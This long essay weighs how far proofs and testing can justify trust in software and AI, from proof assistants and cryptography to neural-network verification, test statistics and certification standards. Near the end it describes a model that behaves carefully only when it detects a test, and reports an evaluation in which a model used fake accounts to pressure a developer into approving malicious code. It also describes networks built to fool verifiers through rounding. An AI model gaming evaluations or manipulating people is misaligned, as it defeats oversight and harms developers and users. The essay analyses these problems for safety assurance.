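John Harrison ran into this limit when he verified the kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light. *HOL in HOL* (2026) describes his two proofs. In the first, he used the full system to prove the consistency of a version without the axiom of infinity, which provides an infinite collection of objects. To prove the full system consistent, he had to add an axiom that provides a much larger collection. Both proofs used a stronger system than the one they proved consistent.

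A system's certificate of its own consistency would be worth little in any case, because an inconsistent system could produce the same certificate.

In practice people stop at a theory that many others have used and examined. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) proves that for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, including claims about what a program computes, Lean's logic proves exactly the same theorems as a particular extension of ZFC set theory. Someone who trusts that extension therefore has no extra reason to doubt Lean's logic on such statements, though the result does not rule out errors in Lean's code. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) used Lean to check both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, including the one that imposes the limit.

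### Proofs that assume a problem is hard

Some proofs depend on an assumption that nobody has proved. The best-known examples come from cryptography, where "provably secure" usually means that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem that is assumed to be hard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, discusses the term in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*.

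Its main example is an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. The recipient picks two secret primes and publishes their product n. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. If n is 77, the message 10 becomes 23, because 100 = 77 + 23.

Rabin proved that anyone who can decrypt such messages can also factor n. If n is 77, the squares of 10, 32, 45 and 67 all leave the remainder 23 when divided by n. Suppose someone encrypts 10, applies a decryption method to the result and gets back 32. The difference between 32 and 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, so the secret primes are 11 and 7. If the method returns 10 or 67, the difference doesn't reveal the primes, and they try another message.

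Rabin's proof that his system is secure is correct, but it assumes that factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved. benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, writes that basically none of the problems cryptographers rely on have been proved hard. If someone published a fast factoring method tomorrow, the system would no longer be secure, even though Rabin's theorem would still be true.

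The theorem also assumes a particular kind of attacker. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker might trick the user into decrypting a number the attacker has chosen. The user then takes the place of the decryption method in Rabin's proof, and can reveal the factors. Most security proofs also ignore attackers who measure a computer's power consumption or the radiation it gives off.

In another of MIRI's examples, the proof itself was wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" digital signature scheme, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break it. The original four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. A proof assistant could have caught that error, but it can't determine whether factoring is hard.

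Weaknesses in the mathematics can remain hidden for a long time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say these weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any had a security proof. They also say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

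In the same statement, the companies write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Such evidence is much closer to testing than to proof. Days earlier, the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had found a new theoretical way to attack some of the mathematical problems used in encryption. The two companies say those results are unrelated to the unnamed weaknesses.

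A proof that cryptographic code is correct doesn't help if the algorithm is weak. If someone broke one of the algorithms in the Verified Garbage library, for example, the library's code would still be correct, but attackers could read the messages.

### How unproved software compares

Users of unproved software also trust the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and somebody still has to know what the program is supposed to do. Without a proof, users must trust every line of the program as well. A proof replaces trust in those lines with trust in a formal specification and a checker.

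Trusting a specification instead of a program is usually a good trade when the specification is much simpler. Fuzzing found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, which has no such proof. One had been there for 23 years, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. Willy Tarreau, a Linux maintainer quoted by InfoQ (2026), says that reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most are now correct. Linux is far larger than lean-zip and attracts many more bug hunters, so these numbers don't measure how much the proof helped, but they show how many errors can survive decades of use and review.

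Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were outside the proved code. An engineer who knows what a proof leaves out can concentrate her tests there instead of searching the whole system, as she would have to with unproved software.

A bug in a proof checker could be worse than a bug in one program, because it casts doubt on every proof the checker has accepted. But the bug doesn't make any of the proved programs wrong. If an old proof passes the repaired checker, its program needs no change. A security flaw in the Linux kernel, by contrast, leaves computers open to attack until their owners install an update.

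The checker's reliability also matters more as proofs grow longer, because no person can read 180 million lines. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2005, in an email that MIRI quotes, that a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten steps if the underlying system is consistent. This assumes that the checker works, and an AI system that finds a bug in the checker has more places to hide its use of the bug in a long proof. The argument holds for proofs that don't exploit a bug, since each step follows from earlier ones by the same few rules. Specifications become less reliable as they grow, because each added definition or condition is another chance to state the wrong requirement, and the checker will still accept a valid proof that the program meets it.

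## What can be proved about a neural network

A programmer writes each line of ordinary code for a reason, and a proof can follow those reasons. The invariant for the summation loop expresses what its author was trying to do. A neural network is also a program, but a very short one:

```
def network(x):
    for W, b in hidden_layers:
        x = relu(W @ x + b)
    return W_out @ x + b_out
```

The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and `W @ x` multiplies it by a table of weights. The function relu(z) returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A programmer writes these four lines, but training chooses the weights and the constants b. Those values determine whether the network recognises pedestrians or predicts the weather. A proof that used only the four lines would hold for every network of this shape, good or bad. A useful proof must also take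 the weights into account, and nobody wrote a specification for them.

People can sometimes specify what a whole network must do. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder. Because the inputs have a physical meaning, engineers can use them to write requirements for the network's output. Katz and colleagues proved several, including that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close enough and on a collision course.

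### Local robustness

Nobody can write a similar requirement for "this picture contains a pedestrian", so researchers usually prove something weaker. A network is locally robust at an image if small changes to that image don't change its label. Let x* be the image, c its label, and f_j(x) the score that the network gives to label j for an image x. For a chosen limit ε, the property is:

```
for every x:
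    if |x_i - x*_i| ≤ ε for every i,
    then f_c(x) ≥ f_j(x) for every label j
```

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can change by at most one on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the formula covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, far too many to test. But a second photograph of the same pedestrian, taken a moment later, is almost certainly not among them. A network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust, so robustness is useful only if the network is also accurate.

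### A network with two units

Suppose we want to prove that the network y = relu(x) + relu(−x) outputs at most 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1.

The simplest method uses intervals. Since x is in [−1, 1], relu(x) and relu(−x) are each in [0, 1]. Adding the two intervals puts y in [0, 2]. The proof fails because this interval is an over-approximation that includes the impossible case in which both units return 1.

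Splitting on the sign of x removes that case. If x is zero or positive, relu(x) is x and relu(−x) is 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, relu(x) is 0 and relu(−x) is −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1, which is a tighter bound than we needed.

We can also prove that y ≤ 1 without a split. Between −1 and 1, relu(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, so relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these bounds, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how the leading tools carry such linear bounds through all of a network's layers and split only if the result is too loose. Interval bounds loosen quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used them in place of some of the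 linear bounds, the final bounds shifted by less than 6 in networks with four layers and by almost 800 in one with six.

Each unit can be on or off, so two units have four combinations, although only two matter in the example because a single input controls both units. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network.

Katz and colleagues found that their tool could ignore many units. In the small network, for example, relu(−x) is always 0 when x lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so it needs no split. This is one reason robustness is easier to prove for tiny changes to an image than for large ones.

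### How hard the general problem is

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying relu networks is NP-complete. The proof of hardness uses 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". Any such list can be turned into a network whose inputs range from 0 to 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the condition above, the network computes relu(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. For each variable a, the network also adds relu(a) − relu(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The sum of all these terms can reach 0 only if some true-or-false values satisfy every condition. A tool that could always determine whether a network's output reaches 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

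In October 2026 an AI model from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean. Anthropic also posted its own refutation. Any argument that used the hypothesis to show that verifying a network takes exponential time no longer holds.

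The verification problem is still NP-complete, and nobody knows whether such problems have algorithms that run in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the problem's size. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to use. One that takes 2 to the power √n steps needs 2²⁰⁰ steps for a problem with 40,000 variables. A faster method for 3-SAT also doesn't automatically give a faster verifier. To use it, a verifier would have to turn networks into conditions, the reverse of the construction above, and might need far more variables than the network has units.

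Recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly to their own output, pose harder problems. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that a recurrent network with only four units per layer can simulate any Turing machine by storing the tape's contents in the digits of a number. Whether such a network ever reaches a given set of outputs is therefore undecidable. The question becomes decidable if it covers only a limited number of rounds. But when that limit can be exponentially larger than the network's description, Bournez and colleagues show that the problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if one exists for NP-complete problems.

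*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that when a neural network controls a machine, no algorithm can always tell whether the combined system will reach a given state, even if the machine is trivial and there is only one starting state.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies a simple kind of transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that reads a text and accepts or rejects it. The paper shows that for some classes of these networks, no algorithm can always determine whether a given network accepts at least one text.

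These undecidability results need inputs of unlimited length or numbers of unlimited size or precision. A real chatbot's inputs and numbers are limited, so questions about its output are decidable in principle, but there are usually too many cases to check, as with computers of finite memory. With 100,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens. Sälzer and colleagues also proved that the problem is NEXP-hard for transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits. As with the halting theorem, a particular network may be much easier to check.

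### What the tools can verify

An annual competition measures how well verification tools perform on trained networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 3,373 problems in the main track. For each problem, a tool had to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

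The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A tool called Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code. These are the winner's results on some of the problem sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
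| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The first attempts at the 186 ACAS Xu problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them in less than two minutes per problem.

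The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 problems let only a single pixel change, which probably makes them much easier. The vision transformers are tiny, yet α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more than a third of their problems, from which images that a simple method could verify had already been removed. A ReLU network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights, whereas a transformer also multiplies input-dependent values by one another, so linear bounds on it are looser. The benchmark limits the transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they label only about 60% of images correctly.

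Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the organisers penalised ACT ten times on other problems, for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks proofs about software. Until then, anyone relying on a proof must also trust the verifier that produced it.

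Developers can train a network to make its robustness easier to prove, but proving it remains difficult. One network trained this way labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of up to two steps for 66.0% of the images. When the developers trained a network of the same design for changes of up to eight steps, it labelled 57.2% correctly, and robustness to those changes could be proved for 35.5%.

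Frontier models are far beyond this range. Most leading developers no longer publish the size of their models, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and about two million times as many as the vision transformers. Memory is already a problem for much smaller networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed almost 27 gigabytes to compute bounds for a network with one very wide hidden layer, although its weights take up only 4 gigabytes. They halved the requirement by dividing the work between two processors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that people will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters, but reports that formal methods so far work only for small networks.

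### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Most verification tools analyze networks as if they calculated with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. The 64-bit format gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, since 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 is 1 in both formats.

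Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to fool verifiers. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a unit that computes a sum of this kind. Depending on the result, the network behaves normally or gives wrong answers. One version read 98.11% of the digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers.

Another version behaved differently depending on the order in which numbers were added. That order can vary with the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed at once. On the same graphics processor, with the same library, this version was right 0.11% of the time when it received images one by one and 98.11% of the time when it received them in groups of ten.

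Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and all of them missed the sabotage that depended on precision. All eight also missed the hardest order-dependent version, although none of the study's eight computing environments triggered it. Five years earlier, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had shown that rounding errors made two verifiers unsound.

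An attacker designed these networks to fail. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores slightly and affects the label only when two scores are almost equal. But a buyer who receives a network and a proof of its robustness from a stranger has good reason to worry about the difference rounding makes.

The same gap between model and machine let an overflow into the summation loop, and the remedy is similar. A developer can specify the precision and the order of the operations, then prove the property for exactly that calculation. Szász and colleagues think practical verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind. Modelling the arithmetic more realistically can make verification harder. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that verification is PSPACE-hard for networks with low-precision numbers if the specification refers to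 individual bits, whereas the idealised ReLU problem is NP-complete.

### From explanations to proofs

Anyone who notices that the two-unit network computes the absolute value of x can see at once that y is at most 1. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such explanations for trained networks by working out what calculation the weights perform. A good enough explanation might make it possible to prove a property of a network without checking every case, as an invariant does for a loop.

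*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies small transformers that pick the largest number from a list, and tries to prove that they are right on at least a certain share of all lists. The obvious proof runs the network on every list, which takes 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. For example, if the network gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the one with the most weight, a proof can check these two steps separately and skip most of the lists.

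A wrong explanation of the network can make the theorem weak but not false, because the proof has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. A weak theorem might guarantee only that the network is right at least 5% of the time. A more faithful explanation gives a shorter proof and a better guarantee, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a way to judge explanations. It also cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

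The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was noise. Even a good explanation of a network leaves small, patternless errors in each part of it. These may largely cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and the worst cases add up. This happened in single-layer transformers that lacked several components found in language models. Gross and colleagues suggest guaranteeing bounds on typical errors instead of the worst ones, but such a guarantee would no longer be a proof for every case.

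Nobody has an explanation of this quality for a frontier model. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. His team is moving from that goal to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. One promising approach is to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and Anthropic has trained Claude to do this with its own activity. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. They also don't bound what the translation omits, which a compact proof requires.

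### Which sentence would one prove about a chatbot?

Even if size, rounding and noise were no longer obstacles, and a tool could prove any true statement about a language model, someone would still have to choose which statement to prove.

Some requirements are easy to write, such as "the model never prints this password" or "every answer is a correctly formatted table." An ordinary program can enforce both by checking each answer before the user sees it, without any proof about the weights. These requirements also cover little of what people worry about. For example, a model that never prints the password could still describe it letter by letter.

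Robustness seems more promising, since a chatbot shouldn't change its answer because of a typing error or different wording. For images, ε defines a small change, but in text a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning, while a complete paraphrase can leave it intact. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* says that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of changes that preserve meaning.

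The sentence classifiers in the competition show how much can be proved without such a model. Some address a real requirement, that a chatbot must admit it is a machine when asked. The researchers collected sentences that ask this question, generated variations of each, and used a language model to turn every variation into a list of 30 numbers. They then found the smallest box containing each group of variations. The property to prove was that a small network classifies every point in the box as the question "are you a robot?" or one like it.

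α,β-CROWN settled every one of these problems, including similar ones about requests for medical advice, and the property was false in 662 of 1,080 cases. Even a proof leaves a good deal open. A user may ask in a way that falls outside all the boxes, and some points inside them may not correspond to any sentence. The language model that produces the numbers has no proof at all. And recognising the question is only the first step, because the chatbot still has to answer it truthfully.

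"The model never helps anyone build a weapon" is closer to what people want, but it requires a definition of "help", and the same chemistry lesson might help one reader and not another. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to bound the probability of an unsafe answer, which is easier than proving there are none but still requires a definition of "unsafe". Developers could use a second network's verdict as the definition, but the theorem would be only as reliable as that network, as with the judge in Melo and colleagues' filter.

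## How far testing can justify trust without a proof

Nobody can yet formally state that a chatbot does no harm, let alone prove it, so developers test the chatbot. The thousand tests of the summation loop showed only that it gave the right answer for those thousand inputs. Tests can show more if testers choose inputs at random from those that users will give, because passing every test then limits how often the program can fail.

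### The 3/n bound

Suppose a program fails on a share p of its users' inputs, and testers try n of those inputs, chosen independently at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how large p could be after n clean tests, the testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
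p ≈ 3/n
```

The last line uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A program that fails more often than 3/n has less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. This is what statisticians mean by 95% confidence. The share of passing programs whose failure rate is below 3/n may not be 95%, since it also depends on how many bad programs people submit for testing.

If a program passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from the requests it will receive in use, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. The program that stored a thousand sums in a table would pass a test of every n from 1 to 1,000, but this limit wouldn't apply because those inputs weren't drawn at random. If 1% of users ask for a larger n, a random sample of 1,000 requests would almost certainly include one that the program gets wrong.

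To show that a program fails less than once in a million uses, testers need three million trials without a failure. This is feasible if each trial takes a fraction of a second and a computer can check the answer. But regulators commonly require that a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems happen less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

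The aviation target is less strict than it may look when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once across the fleet. Each aircraft has many such systems.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask how long a program will keep working, given that it has worked so far. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failure, and an observer started with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. An observer who is confident after such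 a short test that the program will run for a million hours must have been almost as confident before it. That earlier confidence needs other evidence, such as an argument about how the program works.

### Attempts to shorten the test

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet does no worse on injuries.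 A developer can therefore learn a lot from a test fleet about minor crashes but very little about fatal ones.

Testing is also much more practical for a system that makes few decisions. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that only just meets this target, if each test takes a tenth of a second:

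| Inputs the system handles | Expected time to the first failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Flight control software is in the first row. An emergency shutdown system that acts once a month would be in the last, if each test takes only a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli doubt that tests are usually this quick, because slow systems tend to need longer for each decision, and somebody also has to check whether the answer was right. With a chatbot, judging an answer can take far longer than producing it.

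Engineers normally fix the bugs that tests reveal. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to try to predict a program's final failure rate from its rate of improvement. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Frequent bugs show up first, so each fix tends to help less than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a military command system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system could then run without failing. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the new average.

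Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and have the system use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, Butler and Finelli's formula gives about one system failure in 100 million hours. If all three fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help, and the system fails about once in 280 hours.

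John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are harder for every programmer to handle correctly. Showing that three particular versions rarely fail together would take as long as testing one highly reliable program, because testers would have to wait for joint failures.

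Proofs don't supply a failure rate either. Butler and Finelli note that no experiment can determine whether proof or voting makes extremely reliable software more reliable, because neither kind of program would fail during the experiment. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that there were no such problems yet. Proofs of operating system kernels and data formats have since made that judgement look dated. They also objected, as Fetzer did, that a proof covers only a formal description of the product, and that objection still holds.

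### When someone else chooses the inputs

All these calculations assume that a system will be used much as it was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. Attackers create a more serious problem, since they look for inputs that random tests miss.

A program might work perfectly except that it unlocks every file when it receives one particular 64-bit number. Each random test has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of using that number, so three million tests will almost certainly pass. The testers would correctly conclude that fewer than one in a million random inputs cause a failure, but a person who knows the number can make the program fail every time.

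An attacker might know which number triggers the failure because she read the code or planted the number there herself. She might also find it by making small changes to an input and watching how the program responds. A failure rate measured on ordinary users doesn't measure what she can do. Carlini used Claude Code to find a flaw in Linux that had remained through 23 years of ordinary use.

Companies hire people to attack their systems before criminals do. If experts fail to break a system in a month, others with similar skills and tools will probably need at least a few weeks. This evidence is useful, but it gives no 3/n bound on the failure rate, because the experts' attempts are not a random sample of future attacks. It also becomes less useful when attackers get better tools. A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, whoever chose it, so it still holds against stronger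 attackers unless they find a way around its assumptions.

### When a model can recognise a test

An AI model can break the assumption without any attacker, by behaving differently when it detects a test. The simplest case would look like this:

```
def model(x):
    if looks_like_a_test(x):
        return careful(x)
    return careless(x)
```

A tester could run a million tests on this program, see no failures, and learn a good deal about `careful` but nothing about `careless`. No real model contains such a line, but training can produce a similar result. If developers reward good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well only in those situations.

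Evaluators already find it hard to rule out that a model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Anthropic models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or knew they were being tested. Both explanations predict the same test results but very different behaviour in use. In a March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had warned that this kind of awareness may weaken the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

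Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but more realistic tests can affect real people. In the AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. AI developers can also study records of ordinary use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. These records show how the model responds to the inputs it receives in actual use, but they contain few of the most important situations, in which it could do great harm.

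Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies report how their models score on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If a benchmark influenced training, it no longer provides a random sample of the model's behavior.

### When the system changes

The 3/n bound also assumes that the tested system is the one people will use, but fixing a bug produces a different program. Most models of how software improves assume that every fix works, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to regain confidence from testing alone except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

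If test miles count only for the software version that drove them, a self-driving fleet's count returns to zero with every update. In practice, engineers argue that an update changed little and that most of the old miles still count. This may be a good argument, but it relies on reasoning about the code, not on test results. It is harder to make for neural networks, because a round of further training can change every weight at once. A proof also needs repair after a change, but repairing it doesn't require waiting to see whether rare failures occur.

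Developers could instead rely on the track record of their methods. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a company has used the same method for n products and all of them met the target, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next product a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it too. After ten successes, the next product would still have a one in twelve chance of missing the target. They consider even this estimate optimistic because it assumes the new product is just like the old ones.

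### What certifiers accept

Regulators approve critical software even though nobody can test it for 340,000 years. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recounts that Britain's aviation regulator certified the Airbus A320 while admitting that it couldn't fully verify the aircraft's software. Certifiers mostly examine how developers wrote and checked a program, and the role they give to proof varies.

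In aviation, a manufacturer can get credit for a proof but doesn't have to supply one. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets no failure rate for a program. It also gives no guidance on models that predict reliability, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Instead, manufacturers must trace every piece of code to a requirement, review it and test it. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A line such as `if a and b` needs three tests, one with both conditions true and two in which only one of them is false.

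A supplement called DO-333 lets manufacturers replace some of these reviews and tests with proofs. They must show that their method is sound and still run tests on the actual hardware, which addresses Fetzer's objection.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems, comes closest to requiring a proof. At EAL7, the highest of its seven levels, the developer must write a formal model of the security policy and prove that formal descriptions of the product's behaviour and design agree. The link from the design to the code can remain informal, so the seL4 team's proof, which covers the C code, goes further in this respect than EAL7 requires. Developers need to reach EAL7 only if a customer or a law requires it.

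IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. At its strictest level, SIL 4, a system that operates continuously may have at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The standard "highly recommends" formal proof for software at this level, and a developer who leaves it out has to justify the decision. It also highly recommends statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, however, that another part of the standard acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate such reliability by this method. By the 3/n bound, demonstrating it would take 34,000 years of operation without a failure.

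Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and take measures against attackers who tamper with training data or design inputs to fool the model. The article gives no numbers and leaves the methods of measurement largely to later benchmarks and standards. It doesn't mention proof, so a developer could comply using tests alone.

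The European aviation regulator, EASA, has written more detailed guidance on machine learning. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers systems that assist a human operator or work alongside one, and in November 2025 EASA proposed turning this work into formal guidance for industry. Developers have to define the conditions under which a system may operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and monitor whether the system stays within them. The concept paper does not cover systems that keep learning in use. These rules help ensure that the two assumptions behind the 3/n bound hold. EASA accepts formal methods as one way to show that a network is stable, so a proof can again count as evidence without being compulsory. This option is realistic for networks small enough for verification tools to handle.

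None of these standards requires anyone to prove that an entire AI system is safe, although some researchers want the law to do so.

### A safety case for frontier models

No comparable standard exists for frontier models, the most capable models of the leading AI companies. The developers write their own arguments that the risk is low, and sometimes let outsiders review them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July, before it released Claude Opus 5. A central question in the report is whether a model might cause a catastrophe because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

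Counting catastrophes can't establish how likely people are to lose control of AI. People have used chatbots for about 48 months since ChatGPT appeared, without such a catastrophe. Even if the models hadn't changed, the 3/n bound on the risk would still be about 6% a month. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that it is hard to bound confidently even over months.

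Anthropic therefore combines several kinds of evidence. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that its alignment tests would probably have revealed severe misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from any misalignment that remained. It also cites its experience with earlier models. This argument from a company's record, of the kind Littlewood and Strigini analysed, depends on the new models being like the old ones. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

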